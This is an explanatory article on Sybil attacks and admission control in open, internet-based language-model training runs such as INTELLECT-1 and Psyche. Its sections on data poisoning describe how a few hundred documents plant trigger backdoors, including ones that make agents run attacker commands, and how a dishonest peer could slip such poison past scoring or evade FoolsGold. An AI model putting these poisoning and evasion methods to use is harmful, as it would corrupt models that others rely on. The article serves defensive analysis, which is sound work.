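# Contributor admission and Sybil resistance in open model training runs

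## Open training runs and the problem of false identities

An open training run trains one AI model on machines that belong to several independent parties and communicate over the internet. Most large language models are instead trained by a single company in a closed data centre, on identical chips joined by very fast links. The operator of an open run is the organisation that starts it, maintains its software and coordinating servers, and asks others to supply the computing power. These contributors may be universities, independent researchers or people with a good graphics card at home. Each machine or process that a contributor runs under one identity is a peer, and one contributor may have many peers.

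Open runs appeal to groups that could never buy their own data centre, but the operator must decide which strangers may join, and it often knows a newcomer only by an identity the newcomer made up. A party that joins under fifty identities will collect fifty shares of whatever the run gives out per identity, whether that is money, votes or influence on the finished model.

### How an open run trains a model

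A language model consists of a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts text well. In the most common form of open run, every peer trains a full copy of the model on a different portion of the text, and the copies then have to be reconciled. Data centres do this after every batch of text, but home connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical upload speed at 60 megabits per second and calculates that, at that speed, training a model of 671 billion parameters would take about 5,000 years if the copies were reconciled after every batch.

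The remedy is for each peer to train alone for a while and exchange results seldom. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run of this kind, which produced a model of 72 billion parameters. At the start of a round all peers hold the same parameters, θ. Each peer takes thirty training steps on the text assigned to it and ends with slightly different parameters of its own. It subtracts these from θ, which gives its update, Δ, and compresses the update more than 146-fold. Every peer then downloads the updates and computes the same new parameters:

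θ′ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here n is the number of updates in the round and α is a step size, which was 1 for most of the run. With α = 1, and ignoring compression, the new model is the plain average of the n separately trained copies. Each update has a weight of 1/n, whether n people sent the updates or one person sent them all.

Some runs split the model among the peers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters split into seven consecutive stages. Each peer holds one stage, computes its part and passes the intermediate result on, so a consumer graphics card is enough and no contributor has the complete model. Several peers hold each stage and average their versions to keep them consistent, so each peer's weight in that average still matters.

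The other common form keeps training on trusted machines and asks strangers only for training data. It suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training then strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used it to improve an existing model of 32 billion parameters at mathematics and programming. The project's own cluster sent out the current parameters, a download of 62 gigabytes. Contributors' machines used them to write sixteen answers to each of 256 problems per round, and an automatic test scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Validators, parties that check or score peers' work and report the result to the run, examined the submitted files. The cluster trained on the files that passed and sent out the improved parameters for the next round. Contributors' machines did about four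 and a half times as much computing as the training cluster. A dishonest contributor in such a run can influence the parameters only through the answers it submits.

### How large open runs are

Open runs remain small beside those of the big companies. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10²³ operations. The largest known company run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. The gap is now wider if company runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that open runs were growing about twentyfold a year, fast enough to catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but doubted that open projects could gather enough machines to do so this decade. In *Alternatives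 to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), the Decentralization Research Center found working alternatives everywhere except in frontier-scale training and chip manufacturing, which were still concentrated.

The number of participants is modest too. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the operator of INTELLECT-2, had at most 14 peers at once. Pluralis-8B drew on 330 contributor machines over forty days, and INTELLECT-2 drew on more than 800. In runs of this size, a few dozen false identities would be a noticeable share of the participants.

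### Identities that cost nothing

An identity is whatever a run treats as one participant. Usually it is a cryptographic key pair, which consists of a secret number called the private key and a public key computed from it. Only the holder of the private key can sign a message with it, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022), every peer declares a public key on joining and signs all its messages from then on. INTELLECT-2 likewise gave each contributor a cryptographic address for signing.

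Signatures let a training run confirm that today's message comes from the same source as yesterday's, and they prevent one peer from posing as another. They don't show whether two keys belong to two people, and anyone can generate more keys for free. With Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, an old four-core processor signs 109,000 messages a second, and generating a key takes hardly longer than signing. One such machine can make a million identities in about ten seconds. Expelling a cheat therefore achieves little, because the cheat can return a moment later with a new key.

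### Douceur's result

*The Sybil Attack* (John Douceur, 2002) described the problem before open training runs existed. It concerned peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another. These systems guard against bad members through redundancy, such as keeping a file on several machines that are assumed to have different owners. If one owner controls all the machines, the extra copies give no protection against that owner. The paper calls forging multiple identities a Sybil attack. In an open training run, this means one party uses many identities to gain influence or rewards meant for many parties.

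Douceur proved that without a logically centralized authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a distinct party, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions of resource parity and ...". His proof favours the defenders by assuming that every message arrives within a fixed time and that nobody can jam the network, which the real internet doesn't guarantee.

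The argument begins with one honest computer that has to determine whether two unknown participants are separate. It can rely on a trusted agency to confirm this. Without one, it can only test the participants itself or rely on other members to vouch for them.

A test can separate two parties from one only if it demands something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute or storing two large blocks of random data. Such tests are unreliable when participants have unequal machines, because they must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore present ρ identities. If one graphics card is enough to join, the owner of 64 cards can pose as 64 people.

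If the honest computer tests newcomers one after another, an attacker can use the same machine to pass as each of them in turn, without limit. Every puzzle or bandwidth test has this weakness, because the machine's full speed is available again as soon as the test ends. Storage tests are a partial exception, since the tester can keep asking for random excerpts of the data for as long as membership lasts, which forces the attacker to store the data for all the false identities at once. But such a test must fill most of a participant's disk, which leaves little room for useful work unless the test data is itself worth storing.

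Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, attackers who control q accepted identities can vouch for as many false ones as they like. Fewer than q attackers are enough if their machines are powerful enough to pass the test q times between them. Even one attacker with the weakest permitted machine can create several identities if the honest members do not all test at the same time. It can present one identity to a group of q members, then use the same machine to present another identity to the next group. With 300 honest members and a requirement of ten vouchers, this yields thirty identities.

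A system without an authority is therefore safe only if all participants have nearly identical resources, everyone tests every identity at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad participants in the whole system. Open training runs fall far short of these conditions. Pluralis-8B used consumer cards of very different strength, and its peers joined 669 times and left 607 times in forty days, so there was never a fixed membership that could all be tested at once. Peers in Covenant-72B were expected to bring at least eight data-centre chips each, and some brought more.

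The result also applies only to systems that have no authority, and most open runs have an operator who could act as one, so the difficulty there is practical. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party gets exactly one identity, and that in practice somebody has to do this by hand or in person, which can be costly in a large system. Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. A network that recognises machines by their internet addresses, for example, depends on the bodies that allocate those addresses, and Douceur warned that an unrelated change in the allocation rules could undo its protection.

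Operators who do not want to vet people can still aim for a weaker guarantee than one identity per party. If every identity must pass a resource test at the same time, an attacker with ρ times the minimum resources can maintain only about ρ identities. The attacker can still create false identities, but their number is limited by the attacker's resources. Much of the later work on open runs builds on this compromise.

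### What an attacker wants, and which check should stop it

A party may use many identities to gain influence over the model, since each accepted update has a weight in the average and more identities mean more weight. It may also use them to collect unearned rewards, for instance by submitting the same work under several names, or to control the checking process. Gorbunov and colleagues draw validators at random from the peers, so a party with enough peers will sometimes check its own work. In runs that split the model into pieces, a party may join under enough identities to collect every piece. *Unextractable Protocol Models (2026)* calls this the "piecewise Sybil attack" and proposes defending against it with random reversible transformations at the boundaries between pieces.

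Defences against all this fall under admission or verification. Admission is the decision whether an identity may join a run, and on what conditions. Verification is the check that a peer did the work it reports. If a run allows each person one place, someone could still register twenty keys, rent twenty machines and have each do its assigned work correctly. All twenty would pass verification, but admission would have failed, because one person would hold twenty places and could later use them for something else. INTELLECT-2 kept the two steps separate. A machine had to register and wait for an invitation before it could contribute, and validators checked its files only later.

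Many projects describe their runs as permissionless, which should mean that anyone who meets published conditions may join without case-by-case approval, but the term is used loosely. Jaghouar and colleagues apply it to INTELLECT-2, which used invitations. Avraham and colleagues apply it to Pluralis-8B, where a gatekeeping server called the Authorizer checks each newcomer's software and controls how quickly new peers enter. Judging how hard it is for one participant to join twice therefore requires looking at a run's actual admission rule.

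Admission methods differ mainly in how hard they make it to get another identity. An operator can admit only contributors it has individually approved and put on a whitelist, as INTELLECT-1 and Psyche did. It can also give out free accounts and limit how they join, as the Pluralis runs did. INTELLECT-2 relied on a stake, a deposit that a contributor locks up and can lose, which is called slashing. The Templar runs, including Covenant-72B, combine paid places with a ranking of the peers. Other designs require trial work from newcomers before their results count, or raise a contributor's standing as it builds a record of good work.

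## What an attacker gains from many identities

Suppose n honest identities and k false ones all send updates of equal weight in a round. The attacker's share, meaning the fraction of the averaging weight that one attacker controls, is

s = k / (n + k)

In a run with 13 honest peers, an attacker with one machine and one identity holds 1/14 of the average, or 7%. With five identities on the same machine, the attacker holds 5/18, or 28%. Holding a share s against n honest peers takes k = n × s / (1 − s) identities, so in this run the attacker needs seven to hold a third of the average and thirteen to hold half.

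One machine can't do five machines' training in the same time, but if nobody checks the work, it can still fill five places, for example by training a fifth as long under each identity or by sending near-copies of a single update.

A modest share of the identities can be enough to corrupt a model on a narrow task. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) studied federated learning, in which participants such as phones or hospitals train a shared model on private data and send in only their updates. Ten honest participants each held pictures of a different handwritten digit. When one false participant trained on 1s labelled as 7s, the finished model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two false participants, the figure was 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The attacker held just 17% of the identities, but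 only one honest participant had any 1s, so false participants outnumbered honest ones two to one on that digit.

Runs that split the model among peers, as Pluralis-8B did, have a similar weak point. If 70 honest peers are spread evenly over seven stages, each stage has ten. Five false identities would make up only 7% of the run's peers, but they would contribute a third of one stage's average if they all got into that stage.

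### Weighting by verified work

An operator can remove this gain by weighting each identity by the work it has demonstrably done. Suppose the 13 honest machines and the attacker's machine each do one unit of work per round. The attacker's share is then 1/14, whether it uses one identity or splits its work evenly among five. In general, if the honest peers do W units and the attacker does a, its share is a / (W + a), which does not depend on the number of identities k. To reach 28%, the attacker must now do five machines' worth of work, rather than register five identities for one machine.

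This holds only if contributions are verified. The usual averaging rule in federated learning weights each participant by the number of training examples it declares, and Fung and colleagues point out that anyone can inflate that number by copying their own data.

Payment and influence can also follow different rules in the same run. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the scoring system of the Templar runs, which pays peers roughly by the square of their score. If scores were proportional to work, a machine split over k identities would earn k × (1/k)² = 1/k of what it earned under one. The square is meant to encourage someone with ten graphics cards to register one strong peer instead of ten weak ones. But in the paper's run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the fifteen top-ranked peers each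 had an equal 1/15 share of the averaged update. An attacker who got five identities into the top fifteen would earn less than with one identity but control a third of the update.

### Robust averaging

A single extreme value can dominate a plain average. If 13 peers propose raising a parameter by 1 and one proposes lowering it by 1,000, the average lowers it by about 70. Robust averaging rules limit this by discarding or shrinking values that stand apart from the rest. To identify those values, each rule assumes that false identities are below some fraction of the total. The last column of the table shows how many false identities it takes to break that assumption in the run with 13 honest peers.

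| Rule | How it combines updates | Assumption about false identities | Number that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, cutting 20% at each end | For each parameter, drops the highest and lowest fifth of the values and averages the rest | At most 20% | 4 |
| Multi-Krum | Drops the updates farthest from their neighbours and averages the rest | At most a third | 7 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update closest to its nearest neighbours | f false among N, with N > 2f + 2 | 11 |
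| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | Under half | 13 |
| Centred clipping | Shrinks any update that lies too far from a reference point, then averages | Under half | 13 |

An attacker with free keys can reach every number in the last column. The proofs behind the rules remain valid, but they assume a limit on how many participants are dishonest, and a Sybil attack lets one dishonest participant count as thirteen.

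Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, measured the effect of attacks on either side of the threshold. Ten simulated hospitals trained a small model (4,225 parameters) on real patient records to predict deaths in hospital. False hospitals joined at round 10. In one version of the attack, the false hospitals trained normally on real records with the outcomes swapped, so their updates looked normal in size. The scores below are the chance that the finished model ranks a patient who died as riskier than one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower score means the model has learned the relationship backwards.

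| Defence | 5 false hospitals (33%) | 10 false hospitals (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Clipping to the median size | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold (similarity check) | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Whitelist, then plain average | 0.872 | 0.873 |

When a third of the hospitals were false, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all held up. At half, all three did worse than the plain average, because the false hospitals formed the larger coherent group and the rules treated honest updates as outliers. Rules that needed the number of false hospitals received the true figure, which an operator under attack would not know. The model was tiny, so the exact scores are weak evidence about language models, but the thresholds come from counting honest and false participants and should carry over.

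The whitelist admitted only hospitals that a trusted body had certified, but it did not protect against dishonest hospitals among them. When the two largest certified hospitals swapped their own labels, the score fell to 0.411 with the whitelist and a plain average, compared with 0.893 with the whitelist and the median. Admission control kept the dishonest share small enough for the median to handle.

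An attacker who stays under the threshold can still damage a run. Gorbunov and colleagues use centred clipping to limit the damage in any one step, but note that an attacker can get round the limit by pushing a little in the same direction over many steps. They therefore add validators who recompute other peers' work. Robust aggregation rules also assume that honest updates resemble one another. This is reasonable when all peers train on random slices of the same text, but not when, for example, hospitals train on data from different kinds of patients.

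The Templar runs rescale updates for a more limited purpose. In the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues scaled every update relative to the median size so that no participant could dominate the average by sending enormous numbers. An attacker's influence then depends mainly on how many identities it controls. With more than half of them, it could also set the median size. Clipping failed this way in the hospital test, where 15 of 25 participants were false and sent oversized random updates.

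Rules such as taking the median are harder to apply when each peer holds only one part of the model. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* that each stage receives intermediate results only from the stage before it. With a single pipeline, a stage has no other results to compare these with, so it cannot take a median. Extra pipelines would provide a comparison but would repeat the same work.

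### Looking for updates that are too alike

Other defences make no assumption about how many identities are malicious and look for signs that several belong to one party. FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, assumes that identities with a shared goal will push the model in a similar direction. The server keeps a running sum of each participant's updates and compares every pair of sums by cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Each participant's weight starts as one minus its highest similarity to any other participant. The server then rescales the weights so that the least suspicious participant has full weight, and pushes the others towards 0 or 1. Another correction reduces the penalty on honest participants who happen to resemble a false one.

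The method withstood a test with 990 false identities against 10 honest ones, far beyond the limit of any rule in the first table. It works better as the attacker adds identities, because there are more pairs to compare. It does worst against a lone attacker, who resembles no other contributor. Fung and colleagues recommend pairing it with a rule such as Multi-Krum for that case.

The method is weaker against an attacker who knows about it and varies the updates. In Fung and colleagues' tests, varied updates got through when the method compared all of the model's parameters. Comparing only the most influential 10% or fewer stopped them, but at 1% honest participants began to look like colluding ones and accuracy fell. An attacker who sent harmful updates only when the false identities looked different enough from one another needed at least ten of them for each honest opponent. That requirement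 hinders an attacker only if identities have a price.

Tertulino and colleagues found a worse failure, in which five false hospitals each added their own random noise to a common update. Their share of FoolsGold's total weight rose from about a third at round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the score fell to 0.464. The honest hospitals were all learning from the same medical patterns, so their updates resembled one another more than the noisy false ones did, and FoolsGold penalised them. In a test with ten false hospitals, smaller amounts of noise failed against FoolsGold but defeated the median. An attacker would have to know which defence the operator used, but in an open run the software is often public.

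This failure should particularly worry operators of language-model runs, because their honest peers train on random slices of one text collection and are likely to send similar updates. However, when Fung and colleagues tested honest participants with identical mixtures of data, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, because the false labels pushed the attacker's updates in a different direction from the honest ones. The attackers in that test did not try to disguise their updates.

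FoolsGold also needs a server that sees every update. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) adapts it to networks without a server, where each participant averages only with its neighbours. An attacker in such a network can give each honest participant just one false neighbour, so that none of them sees two false updates to compare. In the paper's system, SybilWall, participants pass on signed records of other participants' past models, favouring those from nearby, until someone has two suspicious records to compare.

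The tests of SybilWall used four image datasets and 99 honest participants, each with at most eight neighbours. With an average of one false neighbour per honest participant, SybilWall stopped attacks that swapped labels, as did some of the older rules. With four, most of the other rules failed, while SybilWall and FoolsGold still worked. Adding false identities lowered the attacker's success, which removes the reason for a Sybil attack. SybilWall slowed but did not stop backdoor attacks, which plant hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The attacker's success was still climbing late in runs of 1,450 rounds. The paper suggests ending training before the backdoor takes hold.

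SybilWall assumes that the attacker has no extra computing power and so sends the same model under every name. The paper mentions click farms as a case that would break this assumption. Its test network also had fixed membership, whereas peers in Pluralis-8B joined and left hundreds of times.

### Checking by random committee

Weighting by verified work requires someone to verify the work. If no trusted party can, a run may pick a few peers at random and accept the majority's verdict. In Psyche, a run described in the next section, peers called witnesses do a related job.

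Suppose a run has 30 peers, 10 of which are false identities controlled by one attacker, and draws a committee of 5 checkers at random. Of the 142,506 possible committees, 22,800 have three false members, 4,200 have four and 252 have five. The attacker has a majority in 27,252 of them, or 19%. If the draw is repeated each round, the attacker has an 88% chance of getting a majority at least once in ten rounds. An attacker with a single identity could never have a majority.

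Changing the committee helps, but each change has a drawback. Using fifteen checkers reduces the attacker's chance to 2.5%, but half of the run's peers are then checking instead of training. Requiring four of the five checkers to agree reduces it to 3%, but any two false checkers can then block honest work, and 55% of draws include at least two. If the attacker adds identities until it holds half the total, it wins a majority on a five-member committee half the time.

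Standard voting protocols also depend on how many identities an attacker controls. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a proposal for federated learning without a central server, notes that these protocols are safe when membership is fixed and fewer than a third of the voters are malicious, and that open networks don't meet the first condition. An attacker with ten of thirty identities would violate the second. The paper proposes weighting votes by each identity's past contributions, which a later section covers.

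Gorbunov and colleagues have each validator check one peer, and a single accusation makes everyone repeat the disputed calculation and ban whichever side was wrong. An attacker therefore gains nothing from holding a majority of validator seats, such as three out of five, and benefits only when one of its identities is drawn to check another. With 10 false peers out of 30, a false peer has a 31% chance of being checked by another false peer. Their experiments include training a language model, ALBERT-large, with almost half the peers malicious. The method requires honest machines to reproduce each other's results exactly, because peers settle disputes by comparing digital fingerprints of the numbers.

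### How little poisoned data is enough

All the thresholds so far concern the attacker's share of identities or weight, but a tiny share may be enough for data poisoning, which means putting harmful examples into the training data. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of that data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

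A peer in an open run handles far more text than that. Each Covenant-72B peer trained on 11.8 million tokens per round, in thirty steps that each used a batch of 192 passages of 2,048 tokens. A peer free to choose its own text could fit 250 such documents into less than 4% of one round's work. It is less certain that the backdoor would take hold. Souly and colleagues spread the documents at random through a single ordinary training process, while in an open run other peers' updates dilute the attacker's. They also found that the attack needs more poisoned examples when many arrive in the same batch, perhaps because the model has to train on them over many successive steps. If so, an attacker would want to stay in the run for a long time, and spare identities would let it do so when the operator expels some of them.

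Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened the backdoor, but they did not test whether it survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models trained to operate a computer by typing commands, with poison only in the first stage of training. When poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts that contained the more effective kind of trigger, compared with 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters. Some effect remained in the largest model at 0.0005%, or half a million tokens, close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

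Poison that shifts a model's opinions seems to fade more easily. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that biased posts in public discussions, at 0.1% of tokens, raised a 65-million-parameter model's preference for the favoured answer by 18.6 percentage points. Instruction tuning reduced the increase to 7.4 points. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15% of the effect.

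General damage to a model, by contrast, depends on the attacker's share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the loss of quality on clean text, Δ, grows roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction, ε. The relationship is Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Keeping an attacker's share small therefore protects well against general damage but much less well against a backdoor.

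Operators can respond by deciding what each peer trains on. In Gauntlet, every peer is responsible for its own portion of text in each round. A validator applies the peer's update to the model and measures how much the model's predictions improve on that portion and on a random one. It then adjusts a running score:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(improvement on assigned text − improvement on random text)

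Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the score changes. A peer that trained on its assigned text usually improves the model more on that text than on random text, so its score rises above zero. The score of a peer that trained on something else stays near zero. In Covenant-72B, a peer that improved the model more on random text than on its own received a negative score. The test also works against an attacker who sends one update under five identities, because each identity is assigned different text and the update cannot match all five portions.

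Assigning data to peers stops an attacker from filling its whole quota with poisoned text, but not from adding a little. Lidin and colleagues let peers use more data than they are assigned, because extra data usually improves the model. A peer could therefore train on its assigned text, mix in a few hundred poisoned documents and still pass. Measuring the model's quality would probably not expose this, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, against 58.3% for the clean one. In Gorbunov and colleagues' stricter protocol, a public random number fixes exactly which examples each peer must use, and a validator who repeats the calculation will notice any difference, including one caused by a single added document. This requires some peers to spend part of their time repeating others' work.

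## Approval by the operator in INTELLECT-1 and Psyche

An operator that admits only contributors it trusts can spare peers the time of repeating one another's calculations to check them. Prime Intellect controlled entry to INTELLECT-1 in 2024, and Nous Research did the same for Psyche from 2025. Neither company's account of its run describes a working check that admitted peers trained honestly, so both runs depended heavily on whom the companies admitted.

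### INTELLECT-1 and its rented servers

Prime Intellect runs a platform where customers rent graphics chips. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company trained a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. Thirty contributors, whom the company called compute sponsors, provided the machines. Each peer was a server with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The run began with four peers and peaked at 14, with 112 chips in total, in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia.

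Prime Intellect wrote in its launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, that "anyone can now contribute resources" through its platform, and that using one's own hardware would become easier later. The instructions in the company's *Rent & Contribute Compute* covered only rented servers. A contributor selected the INTELLECT-1 image, a ready-made package of the run's software, then rented a server with eight H100s and waited for the installation to finish. The server appeared on a public dashboard a few minutes later. People who wanted to connect their own machines found only the words "Coming soon" and an offer to sign up for updates.

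"Anyone" therefore meant anyone willing to rent an eight-chip server through the operator. The instructions mention no application or interview, so entry was apparently close to permissionless for customers who could pay the high price. INTELLECT-1 had a whitelist only in the sense that each machine on this route came from the operator's platform and ran its software, and the operator could presumably refuse a customer. Hugging Face, Arcee, Hyperbolic and other companies joined as launch partners, but the announcement does not explain how Prime Intellect chose them or how their machines connected.

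### How a server joined the run

Every peer belonged to one virtual private network, which links distant machines over the internet as if they shared a local network. Prime Intellect built it with Tailscale, a commercial service. A machine that the network's administrator has not admitted can't reach the others, so the network's membership worked as the run's list of approved machines. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that Gloo, the software the peers used to exchange updates, needs a private network, and that the network also encrypted the traffic. The company did not give keeping strangers out as a reason.

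Prime Intellect was already planning to drop Tailscale's private network because it slowed the exchange of updates, especially between continents. The company began writing communication software designed for the open internet. The private network also kept strangers out, so a later run without it would need another way to decide who may connect. INTELLECT-2 used a whitelist and deposits.

After connecting, a new server had to download the current model from an existing peer. Prime Intellect first planned to let the other peers keep training during the download. The new server would skip training in the current round, send an update of all zeros, and train normally from the next round. This worked in tests, but the new servers' errors rose slightly in their first steps, so the team instead paused all the peers during each download, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The team accepted the delay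 because new peers arrived only every few days.

The pause would have been a serious weakness if anyone could have joined the run under new identities at will. With 13 peers already training, an hour's wait leaves 104 chips idle. An attacker could have stopped the run by joining repeatedly, without sending any bad updates, and between 24 and 48 arrivals a day would have left no time for training. The design was workable because Prime Intellect controlled how often newcomers joined.

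Each peer then trained alone for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, before the peers averaged their results. To do this, they formed a ring and split the model's parameters into pieces, rather than sending complete updates to a central server or publishing them for everyone to download. In a ring of peers A, B and C, for example, A sends its values for one piece to B, B adds its own and sends the sum to C, and C adds its own and sends the total to A, which passes it to B. Other pieces start at other peers, so all the connections are used at once.

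The ring saves bandwidth, but it gives a dishonest peer more influence over the average than its weight suggests. B can discard A's values and pass on any numbers it likes, and C can announce a false total. No peer sees more than a slice of any other peer's individual update, so the median and FoolsGold, which both compare individual updates, would not work unless the peers exchanged their results in some other way.

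INTELLECT-1 removed unresponsive peers automatically. Every peer sent a signal, called a heartbeat, to a shared record every two seconds, and the software evicted any peer that sent none for six seconds. A peer that left on purpose sent a final message so that the others did not have to wait. If a server failed while the peers were averaging, the rest repeated the calculation without it.

Heartbeats detect machines that crash, but a saboteur's machine can still send them on time. Training also suffered when four of twelve peers dropped out together, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint. Jaghouar and colleagues treat this as an accident and consider such failures rare. A sponsor who controlled a third of the peers could have caused the same setback deliberately by switching them off.

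### A dishonest sponsor in INTELLECT-1

The technical report describes no defence against a sponsor who sends harmful updates on purpose. The closest thing to one is a step in the compression. Before sending a block of numbers, each peer cut off any value more than six standard deviations from the block's average, which keeps a stray extreme value from spoiling the rest. But each peer did this on its own machine, and a customer who rents a server usually gets full control of it and could alter the software.

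INTELLECT-1 used a plain average, so a sponsor with one of the 14 servers had 7% of the weight in the average even without tampering with the ring. A whitelist with a plain average also failed to protect the simulated hospitals once two approved members supplied false labels.

A backdoor would need less. A server that stayed for the whole run alongside 13 others would have trained on about 70 billion tokens, and the 420,000 poisoned tokens that were enough in data-poisoning experiments are 0.0006% of that. No experiment has tested such an attack on INTELLECT-1, but the sponsor would have had weeks to repeat the poisoned data.

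It is hard for outsiders to judge how well Prime Intellect knew its sponsors. The technical report's acknowledgements thank 26 names, five of which are clearly companies or established organisations (Arcee AI, Autonolas, Hugging Face, Hyperbolic and SemiAnalysis). Employees of Arcee AI and Hugging Face also helped to write the report, so the operator knew these two well. Most of the other names are online handles, such as "kiteman" and "primeprimeint1234", which do not identify their owners, and one person could own two of them. The company may have held payment details for some sponsors, but the report mentions no identity check, so readers have only the company's word that the 30 sponsors were independent of one another.

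Even independent sponsors could have rented machines controlled by the same company. The fourteen peers ran in at most eight data centres, so at least one centre housed two or more, and the company running it had physical control of those peers, whoever paid the rent. Using rented hardware therefore means trusting the data centre company as well as the sponsor, and approving the sponsor does not vet that company.

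### Psyche's coordinator

Psyche is a system for running many training runs over the internet, built by Nous Research, which develops openly available language models. In *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the company wrote that a model could be trained by "any participant or a subset of trusted actors". For the testnet, the trial version of the network, Nous limited participation to approved contributors. It said it would screen compute providers and begin with a whitelist, then move to a permissionless network "over time". It asked anyone interested to email the company.

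Nous had already tested its training method in 2024 on a 15-billion-parameter model, with machines from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. An operator can identify these established suppliers of computing power far more easily than a stranger with a new key.

Psyche differed from INTELLECT-1 in where the run kept its records. Psyche has a program called the coordinator on Solana, a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many separate computers maintain together, and a program stored on one changes its data only according to its code. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that the coordinator keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next and supplies the random numbers that determine who does what. The run does not depend on any single server staying online.

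Peers identify themselves to one another with Ed25519 public keys, which their own machines generate. These keys replace internet addresses, according to *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* by LambdaClass, a software company that helps to develop Psyche. A peer can therefore change its connection and remain the same participant. The keys are free to create, so protection against Sybil attacks depends on which keys are allowed to join.

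Nous doesn't explain in its posts how a run's creator authorises a key or which account can do so. The coordinator could enforce such a decision by refusing any newcomer whose key lacks a signature from an approved account. Blockchain programs check signatures well but cannot judge the people behind the keys, so someone has to do that beforehand. Nous screened the applicants during the testnet. On Solana, whoever holds a program's upgrade key can also replace its code unless they have given up that power. Outsiders can see changes to a list on a blockchain, but the list may still depend on one company's keys.

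### Entry and witnesses in Psyche

Psyche divides training into epochs of, for example, 500 steps. Peers normally join at the start of an epoch and leave at the end. The coordinator waits until a minimum number of peers have connected, and the peers then download the latest model from Hugging Face or from other peers. The coordinator issues a random number that determines which text each peer trains on, and the peers train and share their results at every step.

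Psyche's fixed entry points reduce the harm that repeated arrivals can do. Each new server in INTELLECT-1 caused a separate pause, whereas all the newcomers to a Psyche epoch share a single pause. Someone who joined one epoch under fifty names would take up fifty places, but the run would pause only once.

At each step the coordinator also picks some peers at random to act as witnesses, who confirm that the other peers' results have reached the network. Storing data on a blockchain is expensive, so instead of listing every result, a witness sends a Bloom filter, a short row of bits that all start at 0. For each result it has received, the witness runs several fixed formulas on the result's fingerprint, and each formula picks one bit to set to 1. The coordinator or anyone else can then check for a particular result by running the same formulas and looking at the same bits. If any of them is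 still 0, the witness never recorded the result, and if all are 1, it almost certainly did.

The small chance of error comes from other results having set the same bits by coincidence. With m bits, n results and h formulas it is approximately

p ≈ (1 − e^(−hn/m))ʰ

For instance, a 1,000-bit Bloom filter with seven hash functions can record 100 results with an error rate of about 0.8%. It takes up 125 bytes, while a list of 100 fingerprints of 32 bytes each would take up 3,200. Nous accepted occasional errors to save space.

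A Bloom filter records that a result arrived, not whether it was any good, so a peer that trains on poisoned text and shares its update promptly will satisfy the witnesses. Nous Research lists "correctness" among the things witnesses verify, but the procedure it describes can show only that peers are active and sharing.

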